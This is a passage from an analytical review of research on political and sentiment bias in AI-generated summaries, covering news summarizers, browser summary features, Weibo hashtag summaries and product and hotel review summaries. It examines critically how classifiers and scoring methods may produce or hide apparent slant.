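Centrist content made up only 4.1% to 22.3% of the output. Right-leaning content exceeded left-leaning content for ten of the 13 models, including all four Llama-3 models, where its share was between 49.5% and 56.4%. The three larger Gemma models leaned further right. Most Qwen models were split almost evenly, but the smallest leaned left and the largest leaned right.

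### Whether the classifier can support these results

The shares of left, center and right content come from a classifier trained on data from *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020). The data include 34,737 news articles from 73 outlets, each rated left, center or right.

When Baly and colleagues trained a classifier on these articles, it was right 80% of the time on new articles from outlets in its training data. On articles from other outlets it was right only 37% of the time, less than the 42% it would have scored by always guessing the most common label. A similar classifier was right 80% of the time about which of the 73 outlets had published an article, so such classifiers had apparently learned the outlets' styles more than their politics. Special training to discourage this raised accuracy on unfamiliar outlets to 51%. A language model's summary is in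 effect an article from an unfamiliar outlet, so these classifiers may misjudge its politics too.

The classifier was also trained on whole articles, but Huang and colleagues use it on single sentences for Equal Fairness. Many sentences in a news summary, such as "The Senate voted on Tuesday", have no slant, and no label fits them because "center" in the training data means centrist politics rather than an absence of politics. For Ratio Fairness, the classifier scores the whole summary, and Huang and colleagues treat its confidence in each label as that side's share. But 70% confidence that a summary leans right doesn't mean that 70% of its content does.

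The comparison with one third has another problem: the source labels come from their publishers' ratings, while the summary labels come from the classifier, so the classifier's errors affect only the summaries and cannot cancel out. The classifier labels 80% of left and right sentences correctly and assigns the rest to the opposite side. It labels 30% of center sentences as center, 20% as left and 50% as right. If a summary were really one-third left, one-third center and one-third right, its measured shares would therefore be 0.40 left, 0.10 center and 0.50 right. The averages for the 13 models are very similar, at 0.38 left, 0.11 center and 0.52 right.

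This invented example shows that a plausible pattern of classifier errors could make summaries appear to lack centrist content and lean to the right, though it doesn't prove that the real summaries were balanced. Running the classifier on the source articles would help settle the question. If it also labeled about a tenth of their content as center, the summaries would not have lost much centrist content.

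The differences between models are better supported, because all the models summarized the same articles and the same classifier scored the summaries. An error common to all the summaries could not explain why Gemma-3 27B scored +0.41 and Qwen2.5 1.5B scored −0.15. However, each model has its own writing style, and a classifier that responds to outlets' styles may respond to models' styles too.

### An earlier study of political tweets

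*Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* measured the direction of political slant in 2024, using nine versions of the older models BART, T5 and GPT-2. Each model summarized sets of 20 tweets that were evenly split between left- and right-leaning, 75% left-leaning, or 75% right-leaning. A classifier then labeled each summary sentence as left or right.

The study's measure, second-order statistical parity difference, compares the balance of the source with that of the summary:

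*score = [(source left − source right) − (summary left − summary right)] / 2*

If a source is 75% right-leaning and its summary is evenly split, the score is (−0.5 − 0)/2 = −0.25. With only two sides, the score equals the right's share of the summary minus its share of the source, so a negative score means the summary is further left than the source.

| Source tweets | Range of scores for the nine models |
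|---|---|
| 75% left-leaning | −0.04 to +0.12 |
| Evenly split | −0.14 to 0.00 |
| 75% right-leaning | −0.35 to −0.20 |

All nine models under-represented the right when most of the tweets were right-leaning. Attenuation would have this effect too, but it would also shift mostly left-leaning sets to the right by the same amount, so averaging the two cases cancels it out. BART Base scored +0.12 on mostly left-leaning sets and −0.23 on mostly right-leaning ones, for an average of −0.05. GPT-2 scored −0.01 and −0.28, for an average of −0.15. The averages for all nine models were between −0.05 and −0.16, which indicates a lean to the left in addition to attenuation.

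As with FairNews, the classifier scored only the summaries, because the tweets already had labels. It was about 92% accurate on tweets, but model-written sentences are a different kind of text. If it correctly labeled every left-leaning sentence in the summaries but mistook 30% of the right-leaning ones for left-leaning, perfectly faithful summaries would score −0.08, −0.15 and −0.23 in the three cases. T5 Base's actual scores were −0.04, −0.14 and −0.25.

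### Why the studies disagree on direction

Cunningham and colleagues measure recall, meaning how much of each European politician's speech a summary includes and credits to that person. Huang and colleagues measure whether a summary resembles articles from left-leaning or right-leaning American outlets. The same summary could therefore lean left in one study and right in the other. For example, it might report several socialist members' speeches on border security in full and leave out the conservatives'. Recall would be higher for the left, but a classifier that associates border security with right-leaning outlets could label the summary right-leaning.

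The studies also apply different standards of fairness. In the parliamentary study, a fair summary covers every speaker equally faithfully, so a party with more speakers should get more space. In the main FairNews result, a fair summary gives three sides equal space, and in the study of tweets, it keeps each side's share of the source. The last two standards agree when the sources are balanced, but the FairNews study has a third category, and its results depend heavily on how the classifier handles the center.

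Findings conflict even on whether the order of the sources matters. Huang and colleagues put articles from different sides first and found no significant effect in 195 tests. Their inputs, about four articles per event, were much shorter than the parliamentary debates, which averaged 25 speeches. A classifier that can't reliably tell the sides apart could also miss a real effect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* likewise found no meaningful effect of order, even though its models summarized as many as 300 opinions at once. Those opinions were anonymous answers to a single question, so many probably overlapped, and a summary could represent one person's view without using that person's answer.

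Differences between the models could also explain some of the disagreement, but the results don't allow a direct comparison. Gemma 3 4B is the only model in both the parliamentary and FairNews studies. It had one of the strongest right leans on news, but it left out too many parliamentary speakers to determine whether it favored any party.

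## How partisan news is reworded

A summary of a single news article can lean through which parts of the article the model keeps and how it words them, but not by favoring one outlet over another, since it has only one outlet's account to represent.

### A neutrality index from 2024

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, used 20,344 Google News articles from 2019 to 2024 on five divisive US issues. They had four models, all now dated, summarize each article once without political instructions, once from a pro-Democratic perspective and once from a pro-Republican one.

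They then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from each partisan set. An accuracy near 50% is no better than guessing and means that the two sets look alike. The index compares the two accuracies:

*index = accuracy (Democratic vs default) − accuracy (Republican vs default)*

A negative index means the default summaries are harder to tell apart from the pro-Democratic ones, which Vijay and colleagues interpret as a pro-Democratic bias.

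| Issue | LLaMA-7B | Mistral-7B | PaLM 2 | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −4.30 | −3.51 | −2.39 | −0.96 |
| Guns | −5.21 | −1.14 | −9.49 | +1.33 |
| Healthcare | −6.14 | −2.83 | −4.14 | +0.75 |
| Immigration | −5.66 | −2.95 | −0.89 | −0.79 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −2.98 | −1.87 | −2.83 | −0.53 |

The average is −2.83 percentage points, and 18 of the 20 results are negative. Vicuna's average is almost exactly zero.

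The index does not measure how far summaries move left or right of their source articles, because it includes no score for the articles. If the articles leaned left, faithful summaries would resemble the pro-Democratic versions more closely than the pro-Republican ones. The index also depends on how strongly a model reacts to each partisan prompt. Suppose a model's default summaries are neutral, its pro-Democratic ones are mildly partisan and its pro-Republican ones are strongly partisan. The pro-Republican summaries would be easier to tell from the default ones, so the index would be negative even though the default summaries had no slant.

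The accuracies were also low. Classifiers tested on the model they were trained on averaged 55% for the Democratic summaries and 58% for the Republican ones. Even deliberately partisan summaries were therefore hard to tell from the default ones, and the index is a small difference between two low accuracies.

### Shared vocabulary and changed stance

Vijay and colleagues also listed the 20 words most typical of each model's Democratic and Republican summaries. They report that the models' lists overlapped on average by 55% for Democratic words and 52% for Republican ones. These figures include each model's overlap with itself, which is always 100%. Between different models, the averages were 40.5% and 36.7%, respectively.

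This overlap shows that the models associate similar language with each party. The words come from summaries that the models wrote to be partisan, so the overlap doesn't show that the models use this language by default.

A default summary can use one party's vocabulary without changing the article's stance. The most typical Democratic words on guns were "gun", "strict", "violence", "control" and "shooting", and a faithful summary of a report about a school shooting would need some of them. Showing that the stance changed would require comparing the summary with its source and finding, for example, that "crime" in the article had become "gun violence" in the summary.

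Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *P3Sum* that existing summarizers changed an article's political stance in more than half of their summaries. Like the flip rate for investment decisions, this figure doesn't measure the direction of the changes, which could reflect a lean, a weakening of the original stance, or random error.

### Collapse to the center

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues report in *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) that summaries mostly move toward the center. They gave nine models 1,000 news articles, divided equally between left, center and right. Each model wrote four short summaries of each article: faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labeled every summary as left, center or right.

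The table shows how often Gemini's label matched the instruction or, for faithful summaries, the article's own label. It covers six of the nine models.

| Model | Faithful | Left | Centrist | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
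| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.8% | 11.8% | 89.4% | 6.8% |

The faithful summaries are closest to ordinary use. Fewer than half had the same label as their article. Across the study, most mismatched summaries were labeled center, a pattern Kennedy and colleagues call "center-collapse".

Much of the collapse may come from the scorer. Kennedy and colleagues also had the models label 12,000 original articles, and Gemini's agreement with the existing labels was 0.205 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With three equally common labels, that corresponds to an accuracy of 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.205), or 47%. Gemini also labeled too many of these articles as center. The drop from 47% for the original articles to between 41% and 44% for the faithful summaries in the table is much smaller than the collapse first appears, though the comparison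 is rough because the two samples differ.

The partisan instructions give better evidence about the models because one scorer rated all the results. Gemini rated 83.4% of the summaries Grok 4 wrote under the right-leaning instruction as right-leaning, but only 6.8% of Qwen's, so Qwen either could not or would not produce a right-leaning slant that Gemini recognized. All the models in the table matched the left-leaning instruction more often than the right-leaning one. Either they write less convincingly for the right, or Gemini is less likely to recognize a right-leaning slant.

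This result also shows that the 2024 index can be misleading. In the 2024 study, the Republican summaries differed more from the default, but in Kennedy and colleagues' study, the left-leaning summaries differed more from the center. The index could therefore show a pro-Republican bias in these newer models even if their default summaries had no slant.

Models do not always move toward the center when they write news. In *Fair or Framed?* (2025), seven models wrote 10,850 articles from lists of opinions. The articles leaned left, and few were neutral even when the opinions were balanced. In about a third of quotations, the models reversed a supporter's view, despite instructions not to distort anything. Such changes may be more limited in summaries, where the model has an existing story to follow.

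### Three browsers and 13,777 articles

Xia and colleagues audited the summary features that ordinary users see in Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Perplexity Comet. In early 2026, an automated script opened 13,777 political articles in all three browsers and requested a summary each time, producing 41,331 summaries. The articles came from 15 US outlets, five each from the left, center and right. They had also planned to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge but dropped both because the browsers consistently refused to summarize their pages.

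GPT-5.2 rated every article and summary for ideology, from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), and for stance toward each party, as negative, neutral or positive. To check these ratings, human annotators rated 25 articles and their 75 summaries. GPT-5.2's ratings matched an annotator's 80% of the time for ideology, 92% for stance toward Democrats and 82% for stance toward Republicans.

The 80% is less reassuring than it looks because about two-thirds of the texts in the audit scored as neutral, so a scorer that labeled every text neutral would have been right about that often. The F1 score, which gives every category equal weight, was only 0.47 out of 1 for ideology. Xia and colleagues note that most disagreements were between neighboring points on the scale, but the main results depend on the difference between neutral and slightly right-leaning, which is also a single point.

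A different scorer might have given similar results. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), five models scored the same 10,000 news episodes, and the distributions of their scores were very similar. But the models scored only original broadcasts, so their agreement doesn't show whether the polished style of a summary would affect their scores in the same way.

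The scoring instructions may also have made summaries seem more neutral. GPT-5.2 had to judge the author's own framing and ignore views that the author merely quotes, paraphrases or describes. Suppose a columnist writes, "These tariffs are a disaster", and a browser returns, "The author argues that the tariffs are a disaster." The summary keeps the criticism but attributes it to the columnist, so a scorer that followed the instructions would rate the column slanted and the summary neutral. This can't have happened every time, because most slanted articles still received slanted summaries.

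### How often the browsers removed or added a slant

The table shows the percentage of articles in each group that received a more neutral summary.

| Articles | Number | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 34% | 30% | 21% |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 53% | 40% | 31% |
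| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 24% | 24% | 20% |

On average across the browsers, summaries toned down 41.2% of pro-Republican articles but only 22.6% of anti-Republican ones. The rates for pro-Democratic and anti-Democratic articles were nearly equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%.

Summaries rarely added an ideological slant. On average, 94.7% of the 8,381 neutral articles received neutral summaries, so 5.3% gained a slant. Xia and colleagues' headline figure of 2.6% appears to be the average for each direction. Because there were more neutral articles than slanted ones, the rates exaggerate the contrast. In an average browser, about 1,650 articles became more neutral and about 440 gained a slant. Random scoring errors, which cause regression to the mean, would tend to produce equal numbers of both changes, so they can't explain the whole difference.

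They could explain much more of the result for Comet. It toned down about 1,080 slanted articles, but the total number of slanted texts fell only 5%, from 5,396 articles to 5,135 summaries. Even if every strongly slanted article had become only moderately slanted, roughly 600 neutral articles must have gained a slant to keep the total so high. By the same count, the number of slanted texts fell 18% in Chrome, to 4,427, and 36% in Edge, to 3,474.

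Savgira, Kreiss and Hosseinmardi (2026) studied chatbots with custom prompts in *What Stays and What Goes*. According to Xia and colleagues, the study also found that summaries reduced ideological bias, and that summaries of news from liberal and conservative outlets differed. Together with Kennedy and colleagues' results, this makes reduced bias the most consistent finding about summaries of single articles. There is less evidence that summaries lean in any particular direction.

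### Why unequal rates can leave little net lean

Xia and colleagues published how many articles and summaries received each score but not the average signed shifts, so the averages below are calculated from those counts. Stance runs from −1 (against the party) to +1 (for it).

| Average score | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | −0.019 | −0.063 | −0.007 | −0.004 |
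| Stance toward Republicans | −0.244 | −0.211 | −0.199 | −0.207 |
| Stance toward Democrats | −0.100 | −0.059 | −0.071 | −0.069 |

The summaries were more positive than the articles toward both parties. The average score for Republicans rose by 0.034 in Edge, 0.046 in Chrome and 0.037 in Comet, and the average for Democrats rose by 0.042, 0.030 and 0.031, respectively. The increase was slightly larger for Democrats in Edge and for Republicans in the other two, but the difference between the parties was never more than 0.016.

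The average shift favored Republicans, even though the browsers removed praise of them at almost twice the rate of criticism, because there was far more criticism to remove. On average, the browsers toned down 41.2% of the 835 pro-Republican articles (about 344) and 22.6% of the 4,203 anti-Republican ones (about 950). The net gain for Republicans was therefore about 606 articles, or +0.044 when averaged over all 13,777. The actual average was +0.039, and summaries that added a stance account for the difference.

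The result would be different for a more balanced set of articles. With 1,000 articles for Republicans and 1,000 against them, the browsers would remove 412 favorable stances and 226 unfavorable ones at the same rates, for an average shift of −0.09. The same calculation for Democrats gives −0.01. The browsers therefore preserved criticism of Republicans better than praise, although they did not make this collection of news less favorable to Republicans. Someone who reads mostly pro-Republican articles would get less favorable coverage of the party from the browsers than from the originals.

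Edge's average ideology score moved left by 0.044, equivalent to moving about four articles in every 100 one point to the left. Left-leaning and right-leaning articles were similarly common, but Edge toned down about 1,310 right-leaning articles and 990 left-leaning ones, and this difference affected the average. Chrome's average moved right by 0.011 and Comet's by 0.015. Those shifts are too small to interpret with this scorer, because rating one extra summary in 100 a point too far right would move the average by 0.01.

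The averages also combine topics that moved in different directions. Among neutral articles on gender and diversity, 14% received left-leaning summaries and 3% right-leaning ones. On immigration, summaries toned down 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, they toned down 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. Summaries about guns also moved right, by a smaller margin, but this shift could be chance because the audit had only 162 articles on the topic. Guns had the most pro-Democratic result in the 2024 index, but the two measures are too different for the results to contradict each other.

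When summaries of neutral articles slanted, they also usually slanted toward the outlet's side. For right-leaning outlets, 9% of these summaries leaned right and 1% leaned left. For left-leaning outlets, 6% leaned left and almost none leaned right. The browsers may have reacted to the outlet's name, but regression to the mean predicts the same pattern. A Fox News article that scores as neutral is more likely than an MSNBC one to actually be slightly right-leaning, and its summary may reflect that.

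### Whether praise is easier to remove than criticism

Xia and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry between praise and criticism of Republicans comes at least partly from the articles. After reading 20 articles and their 60 summaries, they concluded that praise often depends on positive framing, selective emphasis and one-sided quotation, which a summary can easily lose. Criticism more often consists of substantive charges, which a summary has to include.

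This can't be the whole explanation, because summaries would then also remove praise of Democrats more often than criticism of them, and the two rates are almost the same. Xia and colleagues explain this by noting that anti-Republican articles tend to be about the criticism itself, whereas criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in articles that praise Republicans. They point out that 27% of anti-Democratic articles are also pro-Republican, while only 14% of anti-Republican articles are also pro-Democratic.

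These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because there were about twice as many anti-Republican articles as anti-Democratic ones. The percentages correspond to about 577 and 588 articles, so praising one party while criticizing the other was about equally common on both sides. The overlap is also too small to explain the result easily. If summaries toned down the other 73% of anti-Democratic articles at the anti-Republican rate of 22.6%, they would have to tone down 62% of the overlapping articles to reach the actual average of 33.3%. That is higher than any rate in the table of browser results. The explanation could still be partly right, because criticism can be a side theme without appearing alongside praise.

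All three browsers summarized the same articles, so differences between articles can't explain why Edge behaved differently. Edge toned down anti-Republican articles about as often as Chrome did (both 24%), but it toned down 53% of pro-Republican articles, compared with 40% for Chrome. The gap was wider for right-leaning articles, of which Edge toned down 53% and Chrome 28%.

Xia and colleagues found that Edge, which usually introduces its output as a "clear, concise summary", sometimes writes "neutral" instead of "concise". It did so for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones, or about 55 and 14 summaries. This difference is much too large to be chance. But even if every "neutral" summary removed praise that Chrome would have kept, these summaries would explain at most 6.6 of the 13 percentage points between the two browsers. Edge may also use the word for opinionated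 articles of any kind, and the pro-Republican articles may have been more opinionated. Comparing equally opinionated articles from both sides would help show whether Edge is responding to an article's political side or to how opinionated it is.

According to Comet's summary of one article, the article "argues that" blaming Trump for something was misleading. According to Edge's, it "discusses whether" Trump was responsible and argues that the criticism oversimplifies key facts. Edge's wording presents the author's conclusion as an open question, although neither statement is clearly false.

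Checking the facts in Edge's summaries would not have revealed its asymmetry. Edge was the most accurate of the three browsers, and the source supported 88.3% of the sentences in its average summary. The figures were almost identical for left-leaning (88.5%) and right-leaning (88.0%) outlets.

### Whether less anger means less information

The browsers' summaries toned down anger more than they toned down any political slant. About 60% of the articles expressed some anger, compared with 20% of Edge's summaries, 33% of Chrome's and 41% of Comet's. Summaries were less angry than the original for 56.1% of the articles that expressed anger, and they added anger for only 2.3% of the others.

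Fear changed much less consistently. Summaries reduced it in 21.2% of fearful articles and introduced it in 11.7% of the others. A summary can be more alarming than its source without adding any facts. One article began by reporting that a fire was under control and then explained how it had started. The summaries put the start of the fire first, and their fear scores rose. More often, fear increased because a summary condensed a threat or criticism and dropped the hedges and context around it.

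Whether removing angry language improves a summary depends on what information is lost with it. If an article calls a budget "a disgusting betrayal that cuts school meals for 40,000 children", the summary "The article criticizes the budget for cutting school meals for 40,000 children" drops the insult but keeps the reason for it. The summary "The article discusses changes to the budget" drops both, yet both summaries could score as free of anger.

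Removing charged language from an article, even insults, also removes some information. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) argues that morally charged wording conveys a journalist's judgment of events and the people involved. It presents a summarization method that keeps more of this wording without lowering the summaries' overall quality. Knowing that an author is outraged can also help readers recognize an opinion piece and decide how much to trust it. A calm summary of a one-sided article may seem more balanced than the article was, which is a problem for readers trying to avoid partisan news.

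However, most readers ask for a summary to learn what happened, and an article's angry language may serve mainly to keep them reading. Xia and colleagues cite research linking negative news to lower well-being and news avoidance. For such readers, a summary that omits the insult but keeps the criticism may be acceptable if it gets them to read it.

Reducing emotion can also introduce slant. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested rewrites meant to make news more acceptable across party lines. The instructions were to reduce emotional intensity and use a conservative communication style, while keeping all the facts and core viewpoints. They allowed passive constructions if these would make the text seem less biased. But a passive sentence can hide who was responsible, which Phan and colleagues classify as a form of bias, so it could protect a politician while making the text less emotional.

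The browser audit can't show how much criticism disappeared along with the anger. Its accuracy test measures whether the article supports each sentence in the summary, so a summary that leaves out every criticism can still score 100%. The reverse test would be to list the specific criticisms in each article and count how many remain in the summary, separately for each party.

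## Whether summaries of reviews and public posts turn positive

A summary of hundreds of reviews or posts can become more positive than its sources at two stages. The system usually chooses some of the texts, and then writes the summary from those. The signed shift is the sum of the two changes:

*total shift = (selected texts − all texts) + (summary − selected texts)*

Suppose 200 comments on a new bus route average 0.40 on a sentiment scale from 0 to 1, the ten the system selects average 0.50, and the summary scores 0.70. Selecting the comments raises the score by 0.10, and writing the summary raises it by another 0.20. A researcher who compared the summary with only the ten selected comments would miss the first increase, which is a third of the total shift.

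### Selection and writing on Weibo

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, measured both stages on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform that summarizes posts about trending hashtags. They collected the summaries for 2,421 hashtags from November 2024, the 22,172 posts Weibo used to write them, and all 644,485 posts they found under those hashtags. For the average hashtag, Weibo used about nine of 266 posts. A classifier scored the sentiment of every text from about −2 (negative) to +2 (positive).

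| Texts | Average sentiment | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 0.39 | |
| Selected posts | 0.45 | +0.06 |
| Summaries | 1.04 | +0.59 |

Writing the summaries accounts for about nine-tenths of the total shift of 0.65. Liu and Zhang tested the average signed gap between summaries and selected posts and found a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.62, which is strong evidence that writing makes the summaries more positive. Their test statistic implies that the gap varied widely between hashtags, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. If the gaps were normally distributed, about a fifth of the summaries would be more negative than the posts they summarized.

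Their other tests show that scores differed, but not in which direction. For each hashtag, they tested whether the scores of all its posts differed from the typical score of the selected posts, and found a significant difference for 1,939 hashtags (80%).

Random selection could also produce many of these results. The test treats the typical score of the selected posts as exact, although it comes from only about nine posts, and nine random posts often differ noticeably from the full set. For an average hashtag whose scores follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of such tests would be significant even if Weibo chose posts at random. Liu and Zhang's check on this result has a similar weakness. It measures how far the two distributions of scores diverge, but not in which direction, and nine random posts would also diverge from a set of 266.

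The +0.06 average is better evidence that selection leans positive, although Liu and Zhang report no test of it. Even if posts varied as widely as the scale allows, the average of 22,172 randomly selected posts would have a standard error of only about 0.013, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Liu and Zhang noticed that Weibo tended to choose posts by influential users, such as verified institutions and people with many followers, and suggest that this explains the positivity.

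The scoring problem described earlier may affect the much larger shift from writing, because the classifier scored both informal posts and polished summaries. Liu and Zhang do not report checking its scores against human ratings of these texts. Scoring error could explain part of the shift, which was 0.59 on a four-point scale, but the error would have to be large to explain all of it.

The result may also be specific to Weibo. The Chinese government has long promoted "positive energy" in online discussion, and Liu and Zhang suggest that such policies shape the training data and design of Weibo's system. Having another developer's model summarize the same selected posts would help show whether the result comes from Weibo's design or from a general tendency of language models. The feature was new at the time, and Liu and Zhang detected no effect on the sentiment of later posts.

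### Three explanations for an overly positive summary

A summary can be more positive than its sources because the system makes all sentiment more positive, or because it exaggerates a majority view that is already positive. Attenuation, which moves sentiment toward neutral, can also make a summary more positive if the sources are mostly negative. The table shows scores for three imaginary summarizers on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

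| Source reviews | Constant push upward | Exaggerated majority | Attenuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive (0.8) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Balanced (0.5) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mostly negative (0.2) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The constant push adds 0.1 to every score. Exaggeration multiplies a source's distance from neutral by 4/3, and attenuation multiplies it by 2/3. A constant push gives the same result as exaggeration on mostly positive reviews, and the same result as attenuation on mostly negative ones. However many reviews it uses, a study therefore needs sources that differ in sentiment to tell the three apart. In the fitted line described earlier, a push changes the intercept, while exaggeration and attenuation change the slope. Real systems can also combine a push with exaggeration or attenuation.

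The Weibo averages leave this question open because the selected posts were already mildly positive. The sample sizes in one of Liu and Zhang's analyses imply that 1,567 hashtags had positive summaries and 642 had negative ones. Posts under the hashtags with negative summaries were much more negative than posts under hashtags with no summary, by about 1.1 points. Those 642 summaries would be milder than their posts if the system shifted every summary toward the positive by a constant amount, and harsher if it exaggerated the posts' existing sentiment, but the published averages do not show which happened.

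### Reviews with a positive majority

In 2024, *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* compared summaries with customer reviews for 200 Amazon products and concluded that summarizers exaggerated the majority view. It suggested that models trained on mostly positive reviews learned to emphasize praise and ignore the minority's complaints. This is plausible, but a summarizer that made every summary more positive, regardless of the majority view, would produce much the same results on products that most customers liked.

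On a scale from 0 to 1, summaries differed in sentiment from the reviews by an average of 0.29 for CopyCat (a summarizer from 2020), 0.19 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.17 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for human writers. These averages do not show whether the summaries were more positive or more negative than the reviews. The human summaries had an advantage because they came from professional review sites and had a separate section for a product's drawbacks, which makes criticism hard to omit.

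### Reviews with a negative majority

Li and colleagues used a design that can separate the explanations. Thirteen language models, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, summarized 300 sets of eight Amazon reviews in about 50 words each. Equal numbers of sets had mostly negative, mostly neutral and mostly positive reviews. Another model estimated how likely each review was to support a sentence in the summary. A review counted as over-represented if it matched the summary more than the average review did.

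All 13 models over-represented negative reviews the most, and 11 of them under-represented positive reviews the most. COOP, an older summarizer trained on reviews, did the opposite, and its overall imbalance was 0.048, compared with 0.008 to 0.022 for the language models. Picking sentences at random also favored negative reviews, with an imbalance of 0.008, so Llama 2 70B, the most balanced model, was no more imbalanced than random selection.

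Li and colleagues published separate results for six of the models on mostly negative and mostly positive sets of reviews. The table shows the coverage of positive reviews minus the coverage of negative ones, so a negative number means the summaries favored negative reviews. The last column averages the results for the two kinds of set.

| Model | Mostly negative sets | Mostly positive sets | Average |
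|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.107 | −0.022 | −0.065 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.118 | +0.009 | −0.055 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.118 | +0.016 | −0.051 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.103 | +0.043 | −0.030 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −0.075 | +0.018 | −0.029 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.057 | +0.061 | +0.002 |

Every model except GPT-3.5 favored whichever side was in the majority, as would be expected if they exaggerated. Exaggeration alone would favor positive and negative majorities equally, but for every model except Llama 2 70B, the advantage was much larger when the majority was negative. These models therefore seem to have combined exaggeration with a lean toward criticism, the opposite of a constant shift toward the positive.

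This evidence shows which reviews a summary includes, but shows little about the summary's tone. If a reviewer writes that a kettle's handle burned her hand, the sentence "the handle can get warm" still matches her review. A summary could cover more of the critical reviews than the favorable ones and still soften every complaint.

The direction of the slant also depends on how researchers measure coverage. Li and colleagues asked people to rate whether 25 of GPT-3.5's summaries leaned positive or negative. In repeated resampling of these ratings, the new measure agreed with people 95% of the time about which side was over-represented, while an older measure based on proportional representation agreed only 5% of the time. The comparison rests on few summaries, and Li and colleagues chose ones on which two measures of fairness disagreed.

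The same 13 models leaned the other way when they summarized sets of 30 tweets for and against something. All of them over-represented the supporters, with an imbalance of 0.002 to 0.011. This doesn't necessarily make the summaries more positive, since someone can support a boycott angrily. Still, the reversal makes it unlikely that these models had one fixed preference for favorable or critical views.

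Most of the imbalance in individual summaries cancels out across summaries. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) repeated the Amazon test with smaller versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. The average imbalance within a single summary was about 0.08, but the part that was consistent across all summaries was 0.019 to 0.028. These scores have no sign, so they do not show whether the remaining lean favored praise or criticism.

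### One review at a time

A model summarizing a single review cannot favor some reviewers over others. Alessa and colleagues tested such summaries in 2025 with 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. The table shows the percentage of all summaries whose sentiment class differed from the review's. The first two columns are sums of their results.

| Model | More positive | More negative | Positive to neutral | Negative to neutral |
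|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 21.2% | 6.9% |

The most common change for every model was from positive to neutral, which Alessa and colleagues interpret as downplaying praise. But for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models, shifts toward positive and toward negative nearly cancel out. Only Phi-3-mini, a small model, shows a clear net shift, toward the negative. For all four models, most changes ended at neutral, which suggests that the models weaken sentiment.

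Whether the models toned down praise at a higher rate than criticism depends on how many reviews of each kind there were. If 700 of the 1,000 reviews were positive and 200 were negative, for example, GPT-3.5-turbo's 74 changes from positive to neutral would affect 11% of the positive reviews, while its 39 changes from negative to neutral would affect 20% of the negative ones. The model would then have softened criticism at almost twice the rate of praise, even though it softened praise in more reviews.

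A summary can also be slanted by relying more on one part of a review than another. In 5.4% to 7.6% of cases, the summary was clearly closer in meaning to the review's opening third than to its middle. This would favor a product if reviewers tend to put praise before complaints.

UC San Diego's press release *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes the bias in this research as "a positive framing". That does not match the figures above, which come from the study's July 2025 version. The version published in December, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), has different overall results, so the description may be based on other data.

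### Hotel summaries on TripAdvisor

In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 US hotels with 96,630 customer reviews from the preceding year. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The gap was widest for hotels rated about 2.5 to 3 stars and shrank toward zero at 5 stars. It was also wider for hotels with few reviews. Quan and Shen conclude that the summaries soften criticism most where customers most need accurate information.

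The scorer could produce much of this pattern by itself. Quan and Shen used VADER, which adds up the positive and negative values of a text's words, with some adjustments for context, and converts the total, *s*, into a score:

*score = s / √(s² + 15)*

The score flattens out near 1 as the total grows. Suppose seven favorable reviews each have a total of +8, which gives a score of +0.90, and one critical review has a total of −8, which gives −0.90. The critical review pulls the average score of the eight down sharply, to 0.68. A perfectly proportional summary that takes one phrase from each review, worth +2 or −2, has a total of +12 and a score of 0.95.

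| Favorable reviews out of 8 | Average review score | Score of a proportional summary | Apparent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.95 | +0.28 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.90 | +0.45 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.72 | +0.49 |
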